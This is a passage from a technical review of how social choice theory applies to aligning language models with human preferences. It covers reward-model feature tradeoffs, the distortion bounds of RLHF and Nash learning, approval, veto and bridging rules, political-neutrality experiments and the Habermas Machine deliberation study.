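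Directions alone are not enough if the lengths vary, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even in this ideal setting. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that such consistency is desirable there. With two camps, it would make the model jump from one camp's weights to the other's as support passes 50%, when a compromise might be better.

Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, so real data will never be that even, but smaller corrections can help. In the example above, L overtakes M if raters judge that pair three times as often as the others. A developer would have to know which pairs need the extra weight, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how to find them.

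### Finer features and hidden cycles

Features also determine which disagreements a reward model can register. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss exactly into two parts. Let $P$ be the raters' true win rate for a pair, and let $P_\phi$ be its average over all pairs that look the same to the features $\phi$. Then

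$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)\big]}_{\text{detail that the features miss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{win rates that no scores match}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of a model that knows every win rate, and $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores.

In one example, three responses form a cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer each response to the next. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the model must give both the same score, so it predicts an even split between them when the true split is two to one. If the features distinguish all three, the model can detect the cycle but still can't represent it with scores.

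Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the avoidable loss, with one part due to missing detail and one due to cycles. As the features get finer, the first part shrinks, while a lower limit on the second rises. The result assumes that finer features preserve every distinction that coarser ones make, and that the reward's predictions are no more extreme than $P_\phi$ on any pair. A similar bound holds for DPO. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest with features of intermediate detail.

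If the final layer can assign any score, finer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can always ignore the extra detail. The results therefore don't show that developers should prefer coarser features. In the three-response example, the lowest achievable loss is about 0.038 above $\mathcal{L}^*$ with either set of features, and the decomposition only labels that excess differently. The best results at intermediate detail therefore probably reflect how the researchers grouped the responses or fitted the rewards. The decomposition does establish that better features won't remove a real cycle and that coarse features only hide one.

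Training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably solve these problems either. Dong and colleagues model repeated rounds in which the system shifts towards responses with high rewards. Neither the amount of missed detail nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process can stop only when all the responses the system still produces have equal rewards.

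### Sampling prompts and people

A rule must also generalise to new prompts and new people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both as a sampling problem, much like a jury deciding on behalf of a whole population. It assumes a large population and a large set of issues, some more important than others. The data are random pairs of a person and an issue, each with that person's opinion on the issue. A rule uses these data to pick one collective set of answers to all the issues from the sets that are possible. In AI training, an issue could be a choice between two responses to a prompt, and the possible sets are those that some version of the model can express.

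For yes-or-no issues, the natural rule picks the set of answers that agrees with the most opinions in the sample. Qiu proves that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every possible set has nearly the same rate of agreement in the sample as in the population, to within $\varepsilon$, if the number of sampled opinions $n$ satisfies

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

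for some constant $c$. The rule's choice is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. $V$ is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of flexibility: the largest number of issues on which the possible sets include every combination of yes and no. Flexibility is costly because a very flexible model can match the sampled opinions perfectly and still be wrong about everybody else's.

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so about 2,050 random opinions are enough to check one fixed model's rate of agreement to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether the population is a town or the world. Choosing a model takes far more opinions. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so for a model with billions of them the formula would require billions of opinions, far more than any developer collects.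 Large networks usually generalise far better than such worst-case formulas suggest, so the theorem shows what matters for generalisation but gives no useful guarantee for a real language model.

For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves a similar result for rules that score how well each possible set matches the sampled rankings. There is also an impossibility result like Arrow's. If every combination of rankings is possible, no rule based on samples can reliably satisfy unanimity and independence and, as the sample grows, settle on one order for every pair of outcomes on which the population is not evenly split.

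Limits on what is possible sometimes remove the conflict. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury sentences two burglars and cannot punish the smaller theft more harshly than the larger one. Making the lesser thief's sentence milder never breaks this constraint, but making it harsher can. Qiu calls the milder order "privileged" and shows that the impossibility holds whenever the privileged orders on some issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes. Without such a cycle, at least some sets of possibilities allow a rule to meet all three conditions.

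All of this assumes that the people and issues are a random sample, and more data from a biased sample doesn't correct the bias. Suppose that, in the care-home example, people with the ranking B, C, A are half as likely as others to sign up as raters. Among those who sign up, A's Borda score is 0.64 and B's is 0.45, so A wins, although B wins in the full population. A million judgments from the same pool would only make the developer more confident in A. Weighting the raters to match the population would help if the missing people differed in something the developer had recorded, such as age or country, but here they differ in what they think a chatbot should say about a parent's care.

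## How much average satisfaction is lost by using comparisons alone?

Even with unlimited comparisons, a developer can't always tell which response would satisfy raters most on average, because comparisons record which response a rater prefers but give only indirect evidence of how strongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average satisfaction can be lost as a result. They find that maximal lotteries, and therefore Nash learning, have the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction.

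*Utility* measures how satisfied a rater is with a response, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average utility $U(y)$ of a response $y$ is the mean over all raters. Average utility is a different standard from majority preference, as the earlier example of the offensive joke showed.

### Equal win rates, unequal averages

Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater $i$ chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

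$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big)$$

The choice sharpness $\beta$ sets how reliably raters choose the response they value more. At $\beta = 5$, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. When the utilities differ by only 0.1, the rater picks the better response in 62% of comparisons. Stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, so the comparison data contain some information about preference strength.

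That trace is not always enough. Consider two populations of 100 raters and two responses, E and F, with $\beta = 5$:

| | Utilities for 20 raters | Utilities for 80 raters | Average for E | Average for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | E 1, F 0 | E 0, F 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Population 2 | E 0, F 1 | E 0.1, F 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

In both populations, each response wins about half the comparisons (exactly half if we replace 0.1 with 0.1007). If each rater answers one comparison, the data look like tosses of a fair coin in either population, however many raters we ask. Yet the better response has about two and a half times the average utility of the other.

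The problem comes from the curve of the logistic function. A utility difference of 1 is ten times as large as one of 0.1, but it moves the win rate only four times as far from 50%. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility difference, win rates would give the exact differences in average utility. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other relationship, win rates can obscure these differences, even when there are only two responses.

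### The best possible guarantee

*Distortion* measures the worst case. It is the highest average utility that any response achieves, divided by the average utility of the policy $\pi$ that the method produces, for whichever population makes this ratio largest:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_y U(y)}{U(\pi)}$$

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

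Extending the example to 100 responses shows why every method must lose some average satisfaction. The 20 enthusiasts give one special response a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the other 80 raters give the special response 0 and each of the rest 0.1. Every win rate is again 50%, so a method can only guess which response is special. A random guess has an average utility of about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the special response.

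With more responses, fewer enthusiasts and an even weaker preference among everyone else, the ratio rises towards a limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule using one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

| Choice sharpness β | How often raters pick utility 1 over utility 0 | Lowest distortion a rule can guarantee | Guaranteed share of the best average |
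|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

For example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that 1% of the time, a rater picks the worst response over the best. That gives a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

### Why Nash learning achieves it

Their proof for Nash learning takes two steps. The first replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $L = 1/4$, the slope of the curve at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$, its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. The curve gets flatter away from zero, so $\ell$ is smaller than $L$. Write $d$ for the difference $u(y) - u(y')$. If $d$ is positive, the curve lies below the line with slope $L$, and if $d$ is negative, it lies below the line with slope $\ell$. Since utilities are never negative, both cases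 give

$$\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,u(y) - \ell\,u(y')\big)$$

Averaging over raters turns this into a statement about win rates and average utilities:

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,U(y) - \ell\,U(y')\big)$$

The second step uses the equilibrium property. The Nash policy $\pi$ wins at least half its comparisons against every rival, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Therefore

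$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big)$$

and $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the limit above. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's utilities, or even $\beta$, for this to hold.

### Borda and other rules

For Borda, Gölz and colleagues use the straight lines twice, because the Borda winner need not beat the best response directly. This gives the square of the limit, so their upper bound grows like $\beta^2$, while their lower bound is about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, nearly close this gap by proving an upper bound of

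$$\beta\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is twice the best possible distortion. (Below a $\beta$ of about 3.8, the older squared bound is still the tighter one.) They assume that all opponents count equally, but the bound also covers unequal sampling, because we can treat a response that appears more often as several identical copies.

Together, these results put Borda's distortion between about 3.5 and 5.1 at $\beta = 5$, and between about 8 and 10 at $\beta = 10$. These figures also apply to ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, RLHF's worst case is therefore up to twice as bad as Nash learning's, a moderate difference.

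Copeland's rule has the same upper bound as Borda, and its distortion is also close to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. Some of the advantage of maximal lotteries comes from randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that no deterministic rule based on win rates rounded to a fixed precision can guarantee distortion much below $\tfrac58\beta$ for large $\beta$, while maximal lotteries achieve about $\tfrac12\beta$.

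But randomising alone is not enough. Suppose there are 100 equal groups, and each gives utility 1 to a different favourite, 0.9 to a shared second choice, and 0 to everything else. If raters nearly always choose what they value more, picking a random rater's favourite gives an average utility of about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give 0.9. The distortion of this rule grows with the number of responses.

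### Raters who never choose at random

These bounds rely on raters sometimes choosing the response they value less. The classic theory of distortion, from 2006, assumes that raters always choose the response with the higher utility, and usually that each rater's utilities add up to 1. Under these assumptions, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have unbounded distortion.

Suppose one third of raters love X, one third love Y and one third love Z. They all rank W second, but value it barely more than nothing. W beats each of the others by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins under Borda. The average utility of X is about one third, while that of W can be arbitrarily close to zero.

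The problem in this example goes away if raters' choices are partly random. At $\beta = 5$, the raters who love Y or Z choose between W and X almost at random, because neither is worth much to them, while the raters who love X nearly always choose it. X now beats W by about 66 to 34.

In the classic setting, plurality, which counts only first-place votes, has the best guarantee of any deterministic rule, even though its distortion grows with the square of the number of responses. Social choice theorists widely reject plurality, so Gölz and colleagues see this result as a sign that the classic setting leads to unnatural advice. Under random choices, plurality does much worse than Borda or Copeland, because several equally good responses can split the first-place votes and let a less valued one win.

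Randomness in raters' choices helps only if they make more mistakes when the difference in utility is small. A developer could learn nothing about strength of preference from careless clicks that are equally common on every pair.

### When the policy must stay near the starting model

Training also restricts how far the policy can move from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues set a fixed limit on the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The bound for Nash learning stays the same regardless of the starting model, the limit or how developers sample pairs. The same proof applies because the equilibrium policy still wins at least half its comparisons against every policy within the limit, including the best one.

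RLHF can do far worse under such a limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially in $\beta$. Their example has three responses, here with numbers for $\beta = 5$:

| Response | Utility for 97 raters | Utility for 3 raters | Average utility | Win rate against T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose T appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as R or S. Raters then see R and S almost only against T, and S does slightly better than R in those comparisons because of its three enthusiasts. The reward model therefore scores S above R, although 71% of raters prefer R to S.

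This does no harm if the model can give T, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model gives R and S equally often and almost never gives T, and the KL limit allows any mix of R and S but not enough change to make T common. RLHF then moves the model to S, whose average utility is 0.03, even though R's is 0.19. Nash learning compares R with S directly and chooses R.

RLHF loses a factor of 6.5 in average satisfaction in this example. At $\beta = 10$, it loses a factor of about 500 in a similar example with two enthusiasts among 10,000 raters, while the Nash learning guarantee is still 5. This second example requires T to be even more dominant in the comparisons.

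The example requires an extreme mismatch, because the response that dominates the comparisons must be one the starting model hardly ever writes. A milder mismatch could arise if a developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores. They show that the distortion in this case is at most a constant times $\beta$, which is optimal up to that constant. When the compared responses come from a different distribution, in one representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows roughly like $\beta B$, where $B$ is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and in the starting model. If neither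 frequency is ever more than 20 times the other, $B$ is about 3.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF in the matched case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model, but the bound is weaker than that. At $\beta = 5$, even a method with the optimal distortion can lose 60% of the best average utility. Constant factors also matter, since Borda and maximal lotteries differ only by a constant factor. It appears to be an open question whether RLHF without clipping does as well in the matched case.

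The upper bound for Borda assumes that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If they don't, the bound for Nash learning still holds, but RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

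In practice, developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. The guarantee for Nash learning then covers only rival models that stay equally close to the starting model. This guarantee is weaker, because a method that returned the starting model unchanged would satisfy it perfectly.

### What the bounds take for granted

A ratio of utilities only makes sense if the zero point isn't arbitrary. If we add 1 to every utility in Population 1, the raters make exactly the same choices, but the averages become 1.20 and 1.08, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1. The scale must also be the same for everyone, so that one person's 0.5 represents as much satisfaction as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons between people made no sense.

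Using the same $\beta$ for everyone also assumes that all raters are equally careful. A careful rater with a $\beta$ of 50 who values E only 0.1 above F chooses E over F as often as a rater with a $\beta$ of 5 who values E 1 above F. A method that uses only their choices will treat careful raters with mild preferences as if their preferences were strong.

The bounds also describe the worst-case population, which may be nothing like the real one. In the example behind the lower bound, the ratio reaches its limit only as all the average utilities approach zero, when no response is worth much to most people. Borda can do better than a maximal lottery in some cases. Suppose that in Population 1 the 80 raters' utility for F rises to 0.11, and there is an added response G that the 20 enthusiasts value at 0.5 and everyone else at 0. F then beats E with 51% and G with 52%, so the maximal lottery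 always gives F, with an average utility of 0.09. Borda picks E, which beats G by a wider margin than F does, and E has an average utility of 0.20.

The simplest versions of the results assume exact win rates for a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues also bound the error from limited data, but this error grows as the rarest response appears less often in the comparisons. Their bound is therefore of little use for open-ended text, where most possible responses never appear.

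Average utility is a debatable goal. In Population 1, E has the higher average, but it gives 80 of the 100 raters nothing. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population.

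### What richer questions can reveal

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per rater can be enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The result uses the linear model from the previous section, in which a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and assumes that every rater's vector of weights has the same magnitude. Developers must also be able to choose pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features.

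A simple calculation shows why this can work. Each comparison can be represented by an arrow from the rejected response's features to the chosen response's features. If developers pick the directions evenly at random and give all arrows the same length, the average arrow points in the same direction as the raters' average weights. This avoids the earlier limit because a rater who cares little about the choice between E and F must care more about something else, which other comparisons reveal. But the assumption of equal lengths excludes people who care only mildly about everything.

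One comparison per rater still doesn't show how unequally a response would satisfy people. Suppose responses differ only in directness and warmth. In one population, half the raters love directness, half hate it, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, half love warmth, half hate it, and nobody cares about directness. Any comparison between responses that differ in both features splits 50–50 in both populations, although a very direct response would delight half of the first population and leave the second indifferent.

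Asking each rater for two comparisons distinguishes the two populations. In both comparisons, one response is much more direct than the other, but it is slightly warmer in one comparison and slightly colder in the other. Every rater in the first population chooses the more direct response both times or neither time, while every rater in the second chooses it exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. A developer could then look for responses that combine high average satisfaction with little inequality, or choose a set of responses that together serve different raters. This requires a record of which answers came from the same person, which preference datasets typically lack.

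The extra information helps with average utility only if the voting rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with two or more comparisons per rater, their lower bound still applies to any rule that picks a *Condorcet loser* with probability at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of responses. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other by majority. Maximal lotteries and Borda both meet this condition. In the example with 100 responses, a tiny change in utilities makes the special response a Condorcet loser, although its average utility is still the highest. To beat the bound, a developer would have to be willing to choose such a response, even though a majority of raters would reject it in each comparison.

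Instead of making a second comparison, a rater can say whether they *strongly* prefer one response. Ge and colleagues show that this is enough if everyone uses the same threshold for "strongly". Some developers already collect ratings of preference strength, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale, but discard them before training.

Halpern and colleagues describe two other options. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, can reveal essentially the whole distribution of utilities under suitable assumptions. Developers could also record how long raters take to answer, because response times carry information about strength of preference that the choice alone does not. This would take no extra effort from raters, but a long text or an interruption can also slow an answer, so developers would have to account for these before treating speed as a sign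 of strong preference.

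## Which behaviour can most raters accept?

A response can win every majority vote and still be unacceptable to nearly half the raters. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a controversial tax. Response X argues for the tax, Y sets out both sides, and Z argues against it. Of 100 raters, 51 rank them X, Y, Z and the other 49 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery would always select it.

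Suppose each rater finds only their last choice unacceptable. X is then acceptable to 51 raters, Z to 49 and Y to all 100. A developer who wants a chatbot that nearly everyone finds acceptable would choose Y, which also wins under Borda here.

In the care-home example, the most acceptable response depends on where raters draw the line:

| Choice | Raters who accept it, if each rejects only their last choice | Raters who accept it, if each accepts only their first choice |
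|---|---|---|
| A (ranked pairs, Schulze) | 65 | 40 |
| B (Borda) | 75 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 25 |
| Maximal lottery, on average | 65.5 | 34.5 |

Under the first assumption, ten more raters accept Borda's choice than accept the choice of the Condorcet-consistent rules, and the lottery does barely better than A. Under the second, A is acceptable to the most raters. With the rankings still unchanged, C can also come first. If the 40 accept only A, the 25 accept only C, and the 35 accept both B and C, then 60 raters accept C, 40 accept A and 35 accept B.

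A developer has to ask raters which responses they accept, because collecting more comparisons would not reveal this. As the previous section showed, adding the same amount to all of a rater's utilities leaves their choices unchanged, so someone who finds every response excellent can make the same choices as someone who finds every response intolerable.

### Counting acceptances

In *approval voting*, each rater marks every response as acceptable or not, and the response that the most raters accept wins. Conitzer and colleagues list such votes among the kinds of feedback that developers could collect. They also mention Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a training method that learns from judgments of single responses instead of pairs. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots collect similar judgments, although a thumbs-down may only mean that the user hoped for a better response.

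Approval voting and majority rule would agree if raters cared only about whether a response was acceptable. Let $a(y)$ be the share of raters who accept $y$. Raters who accept both responses, or neither, would be indifferent between them, so the majority margin would be

$$M(y,z) = a(y) - a(z)$$

The most widely accepted response would then beat every less accepted one, and majorities could never form a cycle. The two standards can give different results because raters also have preferences among the responses they accept and among those they reject. In the tax example, X wins because 51 raters prefer it to Y, although they would accept either.

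Approval voting's main weakness is that it ignores how much raters like the responses they accept. It ranks a response that everyone tolerates above one that 99% love and 1% reject. It also always picks a winner, even if only a tenth of raters accept it.

A *supermajority threshold* addresses the second problem by requiring, for example, that 70% of raters accept a response. If raters in the care-home example reject only their last choice, only B passes. At 80%, no response passes. Having no winner is a serious problem in an election, but a developer can ask the model to write more responses. A response that sets out both sides and then makes a cautious recommendation might satisfy raters who rejected A or B.

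If no response passes, the chatbot still has to reply. Refusing to answer is a response too, and raters may find it less acceptable than any of those that failed. A developer should therefore ask raters about refusal as well as the other responses.

### Vetoes

The strictest rule lets any rater veto a response. Among a thousand raters, somebody will object to almost anything, so this rule usually leaves no response to choose. In the care-home example, one rater from each of the three groups is enough to eliminate every response.

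Hervé Moulin proposed a milder version in 1981, in which the power to block a response depends on the size of the group that objects. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, adapt it to language models. Suppose a group makes up a share $t$ of the raters, and all its members prefer every response in some set $S$ to the response $y$. Let $\mu(S)$ be how often the model writes a response from $S$. The group can block $y$ if

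$$\mu(S) > 1 - t$$

The responses that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*.

Suppose the model writes A, B and C equally often. Raters who put a response last prefer the other two, which make up two thirds of the model's output, so they can block it if they number more than a third of all raters. The 40 who put C last can therefore block C, and the 35 who put A last can block A. The 25 who put B last are too few to block B. The 65 who prefer A to B can't block B either, because A makes up only a third of the output and they would have to be more than two thirds of the raters. B is therefore the only response left, as Y is in the tax example by the same reasoning.

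The veto rule uses only rankings to find the responses that the most raters would accept if each rejected only their last choice. It does not measure whether raters actually find a response acceptable, because each rater vetoes the response they like least, even if they would be content with it, and a rater who finds every response unacceptable still gets only one veto.

Unlike the strict veto, this rule always leaves at least one response if we add a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and require $\mu(S) > 1 - t + \varepsilon$ for blocking. To find such a response, the raters take turns striking out the part of the model's remaining output that they like least, each removing an equal share, until only a fraction $\varepsilon$ is left. If some group could block a surviving response $y$, its members would never have struck out anything in $S$, because $y$ was still there and they liked it less.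 The other raters could have struck out at most $1 - t$ of the output, so more than $\varepsilon$ would remain, which contradicts the fact that only $\varepsilon$ is left.

The argument also shows that acceptable compromises need not be very rare, since at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's output is in the core. With a tolerance of 5%, 16 random responses have at least a 56% chance of including one from the core, and 60 have at least a 95% chance. Recognising a core response takes more work than sampling one, and Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of questions to raters must grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. The questions can be ordinary comparisons, or can ask which response in a set the rater likes least.

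The result depends on what the model tends to write, as it does under Borda. If the model wrote A two thirds of the time, and B and C one sixth each, the 65 raters who prefer A could block B, and only A would be left. Chooi and colleagues see this dependence as useful. In their example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority of raters prefers the insult, Schulze's method picks it, because near-identical summaries count as clones. Under the veto rule, just over 1% of raters can block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that the developer must choose a distribution of responses that raters would broadly consider fair, which is difficult when raters disagree about what is neutral.

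### Approval from every group

*Bridging* rules look for responses that people approve of across the usual lines of disagreement. One such measure comes from Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. Its *group-aware consensus* multiplies the rates at which different groups agree with a statement $s$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose 95% of a large group agree with a statement and 50% of a small group do. If the large group makes up 90% of the participants, overall agreement is 90.5%, but the score is only 0.475 because every group counts equally, whatever its size. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. If 85% of each group agree, the score is 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three, so the way a developer divides people into groups can decide whether a statement passes.

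In the tax example, if the 51 and the 49 are the two groups, Y scores 1 and the others score 0. In the care-home example, with the three blocs of raters as groups, every response scores 0 because all the raters in one of the blocs reject it, so no response would pass a threshold above zero.

Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network formerly called Twitter, avoids defining groups in advance. According to *Aggregation*, it models rater $i$'s rating of note $j$ as

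$$\mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + p_i \cdot q_j$$

plus noise. Here $\mu$ is the overall level of ratings, $\alpha_i$ is how generous the rater is, and $p_i \cdot q_j$ is how well the note's slant matches the rater's outlook. The remaining term, $\beta_j$, is the note's support after accounting for slant, and the system selects the note only if $\beta_j$ reaches a threshold. If raters from one camp love a note and the rest dislike it, the model attributes most of that support to slant. *Aggregation* compares this to finding a Condorcet winner, but the comparison is misleading. X wins every majority vote in the tax example with support from one side only.

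*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a related standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should approve of a chatbot's answer, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. To apply the standard, a developer has to ask raters which side they are on and whether they approve of the answer.

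*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for choosing from a list of responses. The rule first discards any response if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the rest, it picks the response with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. It therefore always picks a response, but that response may have low or unequal approval. The rule can also reject a response that one side likes much more and the other only slightly less. If one response has 60% approval on both sides and another has 59% on one side and 90% on the other, the rule picks the first.

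An experiment tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one AI response to a question about it, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Several models answered the questions normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided responses for each side of an issue, and balanced responses with one paragraph for each side.

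| Response | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of response did so on more than 15%. If liberals were a slight majority and each preferred the liberal response, a majority rule would choose it over the balanced one. Average approval would then rise by 0.06 among liberals and fall by 0.21 among conservatives, much as in the tax example. The study can't show whether individuals have such preferences, because each participant saw only one response per issue.

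On every issue, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. That threshold is closer to "neutral" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75), and because the scores are average ratings, they do not show what share of people found a response acceptable. Rejection is better measured by how often a participant's average rating across all the statements was 0.25 or lower. This happened with 4% of ratings for balanced responses, 7% for default responses and 14% for one-sided ones.

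Some participants preferred a response that took their side to a balanced one. Approval was 26% lower for the balanced response among conservatives on abortion, and 14% lower among liberals on police funding. One participant objected that on school vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin". The size of the drop also depended on whether participants were asked if a response was fair or if they approved of it. When the response went from one-sided to balanced, agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2% on average, while approval fell by somewhat less than 10%.

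Such tests require people from each side to judge the same response, which rarely happens in existing data. Stray and colleagues couldn't use PRISM, because its participants wrote their own prompts, or Community Alignment, because it has no political prompts.

### Screening before voting

A developer can also combine the two standards by first removing responses that too many raters reject, then applying a Condorcet-consistent rule or a maximal lottery to the rest. Chooi and colleagues suggest a version of this that restricts any voting rule to responses in the veto core. With an acceptance threshold instead, the care-home example gives these results if raters reject only their last choice:

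| Minimum acceptance | Responses left | Ranked pairs or Schulze | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | A, B, C | A | 50% A, 20% B, 30% C |
| Above 60%, up to 65% | A, B | A | always A |
| Above 65%, up to 75% | B | B | always B |
| Above 75% | none | nothing | nothing |

Screening responses before the lottery ensures that a minimum share of raters accepts the result. Without screening, the lottery picks C 30% of the time, although 40 raters reject it. Requiring at least 62% acceptance removes C, and at least 65 raters accept each remaining response. Removing C also breaks the cycle and makes A the Condorcet winner among the remaining responses.

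The result is sensitive to the threshold, though. In the tax example, X passes a minimum of 50% and wins, although everyone accepts Y. With a minimum of 52%, only Y passes. Sampling error makes this worse. With 100 randomly chosen raters, an estimated acceptance rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a developer couldn't reliably tell whether A or C passes a threshold of 62%.

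Raters could provide the data for both steps with little extra work. For example, a rater who ranks four responses could also draw a line below the last acceptable one. Screening seems most useful for excluding responses that a large share of raters reject, with a threshold low enough to leave several candidates. Majorities can then choose among responses that most people find tolerable.

### The Habermas Machine

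Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

In groups of about five, each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The members then ranked several of the winning drafts themselves, and the same rule picked one. After they criticised it, the system drafted revised statements and the group voted again.

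The 2024 paper describes the rule only as a social choice function that is independent of clones. Chooi and colleagues and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) both identify it as Schulze's method, applied first to the predicted rankings and then to the members' own rankings. According to Chooi and colleagues, each of the four statements that members ranked had won among 16 drafts.

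In a test with 75 groups, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how many people found the statement acceptable, but members also rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, and the machine's statements scored higher. Groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions.

Chooi and colleagues object that Schulze's method is a poor rule for finding common ground because it follows majorities. In a group of five, if three members rank statements X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, the rule picks X even if the other two reject it. Such outcomes were probably not typical in the experiments, since the winning statements reflected minority opinions on average. One likely reason is that the drafting model had learned from statements that earlier participants rated highly, so it probably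 wrote few statements like X.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' success than any other part of the system. That result does not show that Schulze's method did better than other voting rules would have. A 2022 predecessor of the system instead used predicted levels of agreement, and could maximise either the group's average or the agreement of its most dissenting member. The 2026 paper warns that using such scores assumes people's strength of preference can be compared, and may reward exaggeration.

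The Habermas Machine wrote statements for groups and was not a way of setting a chatbot's behaviour, so the experiments changed no deployed chatbot.

### Collective Constitutional AI

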